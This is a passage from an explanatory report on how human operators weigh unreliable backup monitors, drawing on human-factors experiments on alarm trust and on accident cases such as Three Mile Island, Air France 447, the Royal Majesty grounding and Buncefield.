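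The earlier results are averages, which can hide differences between people. If half of a group lowers its trust in a sound tool by 20 points and the other half raises it by 20, the average does not change, and the group appears to show component-specific trust even though nobody in it does. An average fall of 5 points could mean that everyone became slightly more doubtful, or that a quarter of the group lost 20 points. Ratings in the lighting experiment varied enough for this to have happened. After the failures, the four-voice students gave the sound rooms an average of about 42 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 40, so many must have given ratings near 0 or 100.

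People probably differ in whether they trust a system as a whole or judge each component separately. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes trust in AI as specific to the agent and variable between individuals. It is hard to predict from a group average whether one operator's doubts will spread to the other monitors, and the averages come mostly from students and online volunteers.

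### None of the other tools was a backup

A more basic difficulty in applying these experiments to backups is that they measured trust in tools that worked alongside the failed one but could not take its place. In the gauge studies, each aid watched its own gauge, so when the first of eight aids failed, the other seven gave the operator no information about the first gauge. Similarly, the drones flew to separate targets and the assistants controlled separate rooms.

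A backup might retain more trust than a neighbouring aid after the primary fails. If the operator discovers the failure because the backup disagreed with the primary, they have seen the backup be right when the primary was wrong, which is evidence they don't get about a neighbouring aid. The contrast in the lighting experiment suggests that people may then rate the backup more highly.

But a backup might also lose more trust than an aid on a different gauge would. It reports on the same state as the primary, often in the same form, so people may see the two as more alike. The operator also has more at stake when judging a backup, since a mistake could leave the primary's gauge unwatched.

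The tools also failed differently. The faulty aids in these studies stayed in service and kept giving mostly correct advice, while a primary that goes blank makes no further errors for the operator to remember. A primary that drifts slowly, such as a gyroscope losing speed, is a little closer to the faulty aids, but its readings get steadily worse instead of going wrong occasionally.

A direct test would have two aids monitor the same gauge, disable one and record how people respond to the other's alarms and silences. The researchers could tell half of the participants that the aids share a power supply and the other half that the supplies are separate. People who reason well should rely less on the surviving aid's alarms or silences if they think a shared power fault could make those signals less reliable, but should not change if they know the supplies are separate. If both groups lost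 trust equally, the loss would have little to do with the evidence about the power supply.

### When the spread is a mistake

One tool's failure may suggest that tools of this type are less reliable than the operator had thought. It may also suggest that a new problem is affecting several tools at once. The experiments are mainly relevant to the first inference.

An operator can use the other tools' own records to settle the doubt about general quality. Suppose a sound alarm has been right 10 times out of 10 and a faulty one 7 times out of 10. With the uniform prior used earlier, the sound alarm's own record gives an estimate of 92%. Pooling the two records gives 17 out of 20 and an estimate of 82%. An operator who knows little about the alarms except that they come from the same maker could defend any estimate between the two.

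After 100 trials each, with the same proportions, the sound alarm's own record gives 99% and the combined record only 85%. An operator who still used the combined figure would ignore a hundred correct answers. So this distrust should fade as the sound tools' own records grow, and it should vanish if the operator learns for certain that they are reliable. By this standard, the cautious participants in a short gauge experiment with no feedback may have reasoned quite well, but the participants who could see the drones' accuracy rates did not.

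A good record is much weaker evidence against a new, shared fault, so a pilot who doubts the whole panel after a sudden failure may be right even if every instrument on it has worked well for years. The drone experiment had no such fault, and its figures ruled one out, which a cockpit's history can't do.

The same reasoning applies to tools that affect each other. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, studied system-wide trust in groups of robots that coordinate their actions. A sound robot that responds to a damaged one may perform worse itself, which gives an operator reason to trust the whole group less. Lopez and colleagues mention a plant that is safe only when every subsystem works, where designers may want operators to stop using all the subsystems once one becomes unreliable. Operators would then have good reason to stop the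 plant without believing that the other subsystems are faulty. An operator who wrongly believed they were faulty might ignore their readings during the shutdown.

Similarity is often a poor guide to which tools might share a fault, though it is a tempting one. The heading indicator looks different from the main attitude indicator but often runs on the same vacuum pump. A second attitude indicator looks like the main one but has its own power source. If the main attitude indicator fails, a pilot who goes by appearance will doubt the second attitude indicator and trust the heading indicator, even though the heading indicator is more likely to be failing too.

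## How do people weigh a backup that is itself unreliable?

A standby attitude indicator with its own power source will probably survive the fault that stopped the main one, but it can still be wrong for other reasons, so the pilot has to decide how much to rely on it. Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer, as in the pressure vessel example, and researchers have compared that ideal with what people do. In nearly all of their experiments, participants work with one imperfect alarm or adviser, and no primary monitor has just failed. As with a backup, though, participants must act on a source they know is fallible.

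### False alarms and misses

Ideally, false alarms would lower only compliance, and misses would lower only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key whenever it left its safe range.

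One group worked without an alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

The two alarms were equally informative. The first sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and 56% of those alarms were real, only slightly better than the 50% a student could have assumed without it. It was silent on the other eight trials and was correct every time. The second was silent on 72 trials and was correct on 56% of them. It sounded on the other eight and was correct every time.

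The students did not do equally well with them. The table below gives their response times and sensitivity (d′), which measures how well someone tells trouble from normal conditions. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 3 means about 93% correct for someone who doesn't lean towards either answer.

| Group | Seconds to respond to a failure that set off the alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.91 (comparable failures) | 3.03 |
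| Perfect alarm | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 | 2.61 |

As theory predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm complied with it as quickly as students with the perfect one, but they accepted its correct silences less often than the false-alarm group did (82% against 92%).

False alarms affected how students responded to both the alarm and its silence. Students who had false alarms took four times as long to respond to real alarms as those with the perfect alarm. They also held the joystick target less steadily before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong.

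Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, which might also explain the results with eight gauges. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because an alarm sounded on nine trials out of ten. They doubt this because the students then responded slowly. But the students also had to decide whether each alarm was real, so they might have been even slower if they hadn't looked early.

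Other experiments do not consistently show that false alarms do more harm than misses. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on simulated baggage screening, found no evidence that they do when the aid was 95% reliable. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots did better with a traffic alarm that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made both errors equally often. An alarm that is wrong on 32 of 80 trials (40%) probably annoys people more than one that is wrong on 5%.

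Schuler also pooled results from earlier experiments. People more often acted on alarms without checking when more of the alarms were real, and they relied more on silence when more of the silences were correct. So people respond to false alarms and misses in the right direction, even if the effects sometimes overlap.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Both groups with imperfect alarms had lower sensitivity than the students without an alarm, although the miss-prone group's gap was small and could be due to chance. An ideal user could avoid this loss by ignoring a bad alarm, as long as its noise was not distracting. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid has to be about 70% reliable before real users benefit from it.

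*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), an FAA study of a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts, describes how Wickens and Dixon reached that figure. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid. A comparison scored +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it did neither, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for differences between levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

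These scores ignore the size of each difference and depend heavily on how many people took part. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the sizes of the differences in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation.

Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from one research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge. Without them, the threshold could not be estimated. In a simple visual search, by contrast, an aid that was only 67% reliable improved performance by about three standard deviations.

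In a later experiment, Bartlett and McCarley (*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*) compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids helped people tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not. This is consistent with a threshold somewhere between 60% and 85% for that task, although an aid that fails to help does not necessarily do harm.

Overall reliability is also a poor measure of a monitor. If the pressure in the vessel is too high on 5% of checks, an alarm that never sounds is 95% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the conflict-warning tool, which passed the 65% mark when they counted all the pairs of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, but fell short when they counted none of them.

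The 70% figure is also hard to apply to backups because Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people could see the underlying information for themselves. An alarm that is wrong 40% of the time may distract an operator who can read the gauge but still be useful when the gauge has failed. The figure is therefore no reason to ignore a weak backup when nothing better is available.

### How well people combine two sources

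An overseer often has evidence besides the backup, such as engine noise or a glimpse of the ground. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people combine the two by moving a threshold. The overseer accepts weaker evidence of trouble when the alarm sounds and demands stronger evidence when it stays silent. The more reliable the alarm, the further the threshold should move.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to this ideal. Participants judged whether blue or orange was more common in an image of random dots, split about 52 to 48, both alone and with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might use the aid. The table applies six of these models to someone who is right 80% of the time alone and whose errors are independent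 of the aid's.

| What the person does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 80% |
| Settles each disagreement by a coin flip | 87% |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 92% |
| Always follows the aid | 93% |
| Moves the threshold by the ideal amount | 94% |
| Averages both sets of evidence equally | 95% |
| Averages them by the ideal weights | 96% |

The last two strategies require an aid that reports the strength of its evidence, not just its answer.

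Participants did better with the aid than without it, but their performance was closest to that of the two least efficient models. In this example, one of those models settles disagreements with the aid by coin flip, and the other follows the aid in 93% of them. Someone performing at that level would do better by always following the aid. Participants did about equally well whether the aid reported the strength of its evidence or only its answer, so they made little use of the extra information.

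Accuracy alone can't show whether people choose at random or adjust their thresholds too little. If the person in the table moved their threshold half as far as they should, they would be right 92% of the time. If they moved it a quarter as far as they should, they would be right 87% of the time. These figures match the two least efficient models. Bartlett and McCarley cite several earlier experiments in which people moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.

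*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated, with security images, the inefficiency seen with coloured dots. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) again found that performance was closest to the least efficient models.

### Three ways to misjudge a source

People often make the mistake of treating unequal sources as equal. In the table, averaging equally lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the person's own evidence is fairly good. But if the person alone is right only 60% of the time, equal averaging gives 89% accuracy, below the aid's 93%. A pilot in cloud who gives equal weight to the standby horizon and a feeling of being level makes this more serious version of the mistake.

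People also match how often they respond to alarms to how often the alarms are right. Suppose that 80 of every 100 alarms are real, nothing distinguishes the real ones, and ignoring a real alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 80 times, while someone who responds to a random 80 is right only 68 times on average and ignores 16 real alarms. Even if one error were worse than the other, there would be no reason to respond differently to identical alarms. Bartlett and McCarley note that people match in this way in experiments that give them no other information, and an overseer with only a backup left may be in that position.

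The third mistake is to underuse a good source. Schuler describes a 2023 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which participants identified vessels with an aid that was either 60% or 90% reliable. The participants tended to use the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust. People may not use a backup long enough to make that adjustment.

### Checking an alarm against a second source

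An operator who doubts an alarm can check it, if there is something to check it against, instead of simply obeying or ignoring it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied this in four experiments, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* and summarised by Schuler. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.

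In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When few of the alarms were real, they left many unanswered, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In the second experiment, participants could check whether an alarm was real, and they ignored far fewer. They also became more sensitive to how often the alarm failed to sound when it should have. The improvement persisted in the third experiment, when checking took more effort. In the fourth, however, participants with a heavier workload went back to ignoring alarms.

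The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real by changing how often trouble occurred, so the alarm's likelihood ratio was the same for every group. People who answered fewer alarms when trouble was rare had not necessarily lost trust in the alarm. Ignoring an unverified alarm can be right if trouble is unlikely and responding takes a lot of time or effort.

In Schuler's pooled results, people also check more when an aid is less reliable. That is a sensible response to doubt, but checking tends to be harder after a primary monitor fails. In normal operation, an operator would use the gauge to check the pressure alarm. Once the gauge has failed, the operator is closer to the participants in the first experiment, who had no means of checking, and probably has a heavy workload like those in the fourth. An operator who has always checked the backup's alarms against the primary has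 also never practiced acting on the alarms alone.

### When a person and a machine disagree

Two imperfect advisers choosing between the same two options can disagree. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, the better one is right in 79% of their disagreements. An overseer who cares only about being right should therefore side with the better one every time. But people rarely know these percentages, and one of the advisers may be human.

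Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?*, asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map favoured one route, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another, based on separate information. Students who saw the situation as riskier trusted the officer more, but trusted the map about the same as other students did. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

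These are correlations, because the researchers did not vary the risk or the workload. They measured both only after the students had chosen a route, and they do not report how many students followed each adviser. In an earlier study with 40 participants, Lyons and Stokes found that people relied more on automation when the risk was higher. The two findings may not conflict, because Lyons and Stokes measured what people did, while Pearson and colleagues measured trust.

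People can also withdraw support from a human adviser more easily than from a machine. In Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, participants did a simulated building search with teammates they believed were people or robots. They were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error. Perhaps people expect a person to notice an obvious mistake.

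None of these preferences is a good guide to which adviser is right. A pilot whose standby horizon disagrees with an air traffic controller needs to know what each source measures and whether the failure could have affected either one. The controller's radar may give better information about a turn, but it can't show whether the wings are level.

### How trust moves from one event to the next

People revise their opinion of a source as they use it. In Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants looked at a series of pictures. On each of 40 later trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

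| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust by two to four times as much as good advice raised it. A good statistician's estimates would also fall more after a failure than they rise after a success, though researchers often call this pattern a negativity bias. With the uniform prior used earlier, an estimated success rate of 80% falls four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. Unlike the statistician's estimates, however, the changes in trust did not depend significantly in size on the aid's reliability. A failure should count nine times as much as a success for an aid that is 90% reliable, but only a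 little over twice as much for one that is 70% reliable.

Participants also lost more trust when wrong advice led to a wrong final choice. Those who had first chosen correctly and then received wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if their final choice was wrong and 3.7 if it was right. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, since the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Outcome bias may not fully explain the difference, because participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who followed it may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose.

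If outcome bias is real, overseers learn too little from near misses. A pilot who notices that the standby horizon is wrong and recovers may go on trusting it more than a pilot who follows it into a dangerous bank, even though both have the same evidence against it.

Trust also depends on the order of good and bad performance. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people identify the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials, with advice that became more or less reliable. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. It increased only when reliability started at 70% and rose to 100%.

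Advice that is right half the time on a choice between two colours is no better than guessing, so low trust was reasonable at the start. But people were wrong to keep distrusting the advice after it became good. In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues found a milder version of this mistake, which Schuler also describes. People slowly increased their use of an aid that began badly and improved, but cut their use more sharply when an aid that began well got worse.

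Ratings like these may not predict what people do. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey note that research has failed to confirm the usual assumption that an alarm's perceived reliability affects behaviour through trust. A few points of lost trust might not change how an operator responds to the next alarm.

### A backup with no recent record

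An emergency leaves little time to learn about a backup. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, each piece of good advice raised trust by one to two points. At that rate, an overseer who starts at 50 out of 100 would need about 20 correct readings in a row to reach 80. A slow gyroscope failure might allow that many checks of the backup, but a pressure alarm might sound only once.

Years of normal operation may not build much trust either. While the primary works, the backup mostly confirms what the overseer already knows, and such advice produced the smallest gains in trust. Trust may be even harder to build if the backup performed badly when it was new. If an engineer later fixed it, the overseer would have few chances to notice. Participants whose aid improved from 50% did not regain their trust even over hundreds of trials.

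The overseer's first response will therefore depend largely on their prior beliefs, which may come from a label or a description. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search radar images for targets with help from an aid. They told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores and others that it was obsolete. On each trial, the aid also displayed a confidence level for whether a target was present.

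Describing the aid as an "expert" or a "novice" made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students with the "expert" aid reported a target on 15.7 of 24 trials, compared with 12.8 for those with the "novice" aid. Students with the "expert" aid also reported more targets that weren't there. So people relied on the aid's reputation when their own evidence was weak, as it usually is after a primary monitor fails.

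The early trials with the vessel aid suggest that people will underuse a good backup they have never needed, while the radar experiment suggests that they may follow one too readily if someone has told them it is excellent. Neither experiment involved the loss of a primary monitor, and the size of each effect in an emergency is unknown.

As with the pressure alarm, a miss early in a backup's short record is a good reason to trust it less, but the operator still has to compare it with whatever else is available. An alarm that catches 85% of problems is well worth using if the alternative is to guess.

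## What happened to backups in real accidents?

Accidents have real stakes, whereas a volunteer who misjudges an alarm in a laboratory loses a few points at most. In some accidents, a primary monitor failed or misled its users while another source of information about the same condition remained, a situation mostly missing from the experiments. Investigators have documented six such accidents closely, from a nuclear plant in 1979 to a fuel depot in 2005. They can usually establish what an instrument showed much more firmly than what people thought of it.

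### True backups that people discounted

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds. According to the presidential inquiry, the Kemeny Commission (1979), it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the system lost over a third of its water in the first 100 minutes.

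The operators' primary monitor of the valve was a light on the control panel. The light worked, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. The plant's owner had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

The best backup was the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve, which did not depend on the light or the signal. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to shut a second valve, the block valve, at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, later recalled readings of about 230°F, and the highest recorded temperature was 285°F.

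Zewe and his crew had two explanations for the heat. The pipe usually ran hot because the relief valve or another valve leaked slightly, and Zewe remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He also expected the pipe to take time to cool, since the relief valve had just opened.

Both explanations were partly sound. A leak often makes the pipe hot even when the valve is shut, so a reading of 200°F is only weak evidence that the valve is open, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. But a small leak that normally produces about 200°F doesn't explain 285°F well, and leftover heat can't explain a pipe that is still hot after an hour. The crew seem to have treated the temperature as an alarm that was always on, and so given little weight to how high it was or how long it lasted. If Zewe's 230°F was the highest figure he knew of that morning, his mistake was smaller than it appears from the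 recorded data.

Other signs also pointed to a leak. At 4:11 an alarm showed high water in the sump of the reactor building, and shortly after 5:00 the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. But an important gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators took this to mean that the system had plenty of water, when in fact steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. They cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The level gauge seemed to agree with the light, and the pipe whose heat suggested a leak was always hot.

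The blackout of 14 August 2003, which spread from Ohio to eight US states and Canada, began with a primary monitor that stopped without any sign. The control room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media. The first major line failure caused by a tree came at 3:05. During the 51 minutes in between, no alarm sounded for those lines and, by luck, none was needed, so an operator who compared the alarms with the actual state of the lines would have found nothing wrong.

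Before the August 14th blackout, FirstEnergy's alarms failed, and the telephone was the operators' backup. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* includes "many phone calls" in the title of the phase in which three major lines failed. The callers' information did not come through the failed alarms, but the operators discounted it. The final report, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, says that the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the network around Cleveland.

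Discounting a telephone call can be reasonable at first. Suppose an operator puts the chance that a particular line has failed at 5%, and the chance that the alarm is dead at 1%. A working alarm catches 99% of failures and never sounds falsely. A neighbouring utility would phone 90% of the time if the line had failed, and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it hadn't. (These figures are invented.)

| Calls received while the alarm is silent | Chance that the line has failed | Chance that the alarm is dead |
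|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% |

An operator who dismisses the first call is probably right. But if the callers make mistakes independently, by the third call the line has probably failed, and the chance that the alarm has failed is nearly 50%. An operator who weighs each call against the silent alarm, and forgets the earlier calls, would put the chance of a line failure at 2% every time and dismiss all three.

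### Backups that carried the primary's fault

Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima at night on 2 October 1996 with masking tape over three of its static ports, the small openings that sense outside air pressure. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* reports that workers had applied the tape before washing and polishing the aircraft. The tape caused the altimeters and airspeed indicators to give false readings. About five minutes after take-off, the co-pilot declared an emergency and told the tower they had no airspeed or altitude.

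The crew then asked the controller how high they were. The controller confirmed that they were at 4,000 feet, which matched their altimeter (Fear of Landing, *It must be fictitious!*). Ladkin (1996), who collected press reports on the crash, explains that the tower's altitude figures came from the aircraft's own transponder, a radio that transmits the height measured through the static ports. The match could not confirm the altimeter reading, because the controller was reading the crew's own faulty data back to them.

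The controller gave the pilots their position and height. The radar measured the position itself, so the tape could not affect that figure, but it only relayed the height sent by the aircraft. The pilots could not hear this difference in the controller's voice, and could have found it only by asking where each figure came from.

The crew also had two contradictory warnings. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near, suggested that they were flying too slowly, while the overspeed warning suggested that they were flying too fast. One pilot called the stall warning fictitious, and the co-pilot asked how they could not be stalling. When the aircraft first struck the sea, it was flying at 260 knots, but the captain's instruments showed 450 knots and 9,500 feet. *Accident of the Boeing 757-200 Aircraft*, by Peru's Accident Investigation Board, places the crash about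 48 miles north-west of Lima.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. During the flight, a backup was right for almost a minute and then became misleading. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 knots, followed a few moments later by the speed on the standby instrument.

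The main and standby speed displays failed from a common cause but recovered at different times. The left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds, while the standby stayed wrong for about another half-minute. A pilot who had switched to the standby as soon as the main display failed, and stayed with it, would have followed a wrong speed for that half-minute while the main display was correct.

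The stall warning was the more useful backup. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, which the pitot probes do not measure. The warning sounded briefly at the start and then continuously from 2:10:51. The pilot at the controls kept raising the nose, which makes a stall worse. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. An earlier BEA account, reproduced in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, explains that the aircraft's systems treat the angle of attack as invalid and ignore it when the measured speed is below 60 knots. So a low airspeed reading could stop the warning, even though the warning did not depend on airspeed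 while it sounded.

The crew were in the same position as the operator whose pressure alarm might be stuck on "normal", except that the stall itself had silenced their alarm by slowing the measured airflow. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. Anyone relying on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake, when it was the way out of the stall.

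Nobody knows whether the pilots reasoned like that. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they never mentioned the warning, and their displays did not show the angle of attack directly. They may not have noticed the warning, or they may have heard it and blamed it on the bad airspeed readings, particularly if they remembered the brief warnings when the readings first failed. The BEA lists their failure to identify the approach to stall among the causes, but that doesn't show whether they missed the warning or disbelieved it.

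### A backup nobody compared

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to its satellite positioning (GPS) antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change, and the officers still believed the position came from satellites, an error known as mode confusion. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

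The autopilot had a check that should have caught such a fault. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away. While the GPS worked, this compared two different methods. Once the GPS had also fallen back on dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two dead-reckoned estimates. Neither allowed for the wind, so they drifted away from the true position together. The check itself was unchanged, but it lost its independence because the primary had changed how it worked.

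The ship also carried a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio signals from land. The NTSB notes that the two receivers were independent and that Loran-C should have been reasonably accurate in those waters. After the grounding, the crew used it to work out where they were.

The officer on watch that evening had not compared the GPS with the Loran-C. According to Professional Mariner, he testified that he relied on the GPS, considered Loran-C a backup system and did not normally use it to check the GPS. To him, a backup was for use after the primary had failed. But an officer who waits for an obvious failure before checking the backup may never check it if the primary keeps giving plausible readings, as the GPS did.

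Two other officers said that they had compared the systems occasionally, but they logged no results. Their testimony is hard to reconcile with the drift. If the ship moved off course steadily over about 34 hours, the gap between the two positions grew by half a mile an hour and exceeded eight miles by the middle of the voyage. Either the officers compared the systems only early in the voyage, or they did so too casually to notice the gap, or they didn't compare them at all.

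Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* describes further evidence from a lookout, who reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of shallows. The officer acknowledged the report but took no action. The officer had earlier told the captain twice that he had seen a buoy on the expected route when he hadn't. Perhaps he was so sure of the ship's position that he thought the buoy must be there.

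### A backup that did not work

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. The British regulators' report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a gauge that staff used to monitor the filling and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop it automatically if the level rose too far. The gauge stuck, and petrol flowed in for three hours after its reading stopped changing, according to Automation World's *UK Fire Probe Could Have Broad Impact*. The switch also failed, and pumping continued for 40 minutes after the tank began to overflow.

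A level reading that doesn't move while a tank fills is the same kind of clue that revealed the faulty pressure gauge in the earlier example. Staff had seen it before. The slides for *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) report 14 gauge faults in three months. According to *The Buncefield Incident* (Howard, 2013), the gauge was working each time the engineer left but then stuck again, because nobody had found the underlying fault.

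The switch failed for a separate reason. Technicians tested it by raising a lever that imitated a high level of liquid. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, warns that the switch might not work in normal use unless they then put the lever back and locked it in place with a special padlock. The padlock at Buncefield was missing, so the switch could pass its test and still be left unable to stop an overflow.

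This may also explain a disagreement on the site. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reports that the switch worked in maintenance tests, but operating staff said it didn't work and had no confidence in it. Tanks had run for months without working switches. The staff's distrust was justified, but it didn't protect them because the site kept filling tanks. Doubting a backup helps only if it changes what people do, such as how closely they watch the gauge or whether they fill the tank at all.

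The gauge and the switch had different sensors, and a sticking gauge could not disable the switch, but the same people were responsible for maintaining both. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* says that neither the site's managers nor its maintenance contractors dealt effectively with the gauge, and that the switch's supplier had not told either group why the padlock mattered. Under the NRC's broad definition of a cause, poor maintenance could count as a common-cause failure even though the two devices broke in unrelated ways.

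### Sorting the backups

Most of these accidents involved more than one backup, so it is easier to sort the backups than the accidents.

| Accident | Backup | Did the primary's fault affect it? | What it indicated | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Drain-pipe temperature | No | Valve open (true) | Explained away |
| 2003 blackout | Telephone reports | No | Lines failing (true) | Discounted |
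| Air France 447 | Stall warning, while sounding | No | Stall (true) | Not followed, reason unknown |
| Air France 447 | Stall warning, once silent | Yes | No stall (false) | Unknown |
| Air France 447 | Standby airspeed | Yes, for about a minute | Wrong speed | The crew recognised that the speeds had failed |
| Aeroperú 603 | Altitude from the controller | Yes | Wrong height | Believed |
| Royal Majesty | Autopilot's position check | Yes | Positions agree (misleading) | No alarm, so no response |
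| Royal Majesty | Loran-C | No | True position | Not compared by the last watch |
| Buncefield | High-level switch | No, it had its own fault | Nothing | Already distrusted |

At Three Mile Island and in Ohio, people discounted backups that contradicted the primary, while the Aeroperú crew believed one that agreed with it. This is what we would expect if people judge a backup by whether it matches what they already think. That is a bad rule when the primary has failed without showing it. If the primary's reading is wrong, any backup that agrees with it is also wrong, so an overseer who demands agreement will reject every correct backup and accept only incorrect ones.

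A backup that contradicts the primary can be wrong. The primary works on most days, and on those days the backup is probably the one at fault. For weeks, the Three Mile Island crew had seen a light that showed the valve closed while the pipe was hot, and no accident had followed.

The Air France stall warning doesn't fit this explanation, because the crew already knew their airspeed readings had failed. A pilot remarked on it within about ten seconds. Lacagnina notes in *Sustained Stall* that they recognised the loss but did not carry out the checklist for it. Once people know the primary has failed, they can no longer compare its reading with the backup's. They may instead doubt everything that seems connected to it, as some participants did in the experiments with several gauges, but the cockpit recordings can't confirm that this crew did.

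### Accidents are a selected sample

Six accidents cannot show how often people reject a good backup, because when overseers believe the backup and recover, there is usually nothing to investigate. The same is true when pilots cope with an instrument failure.

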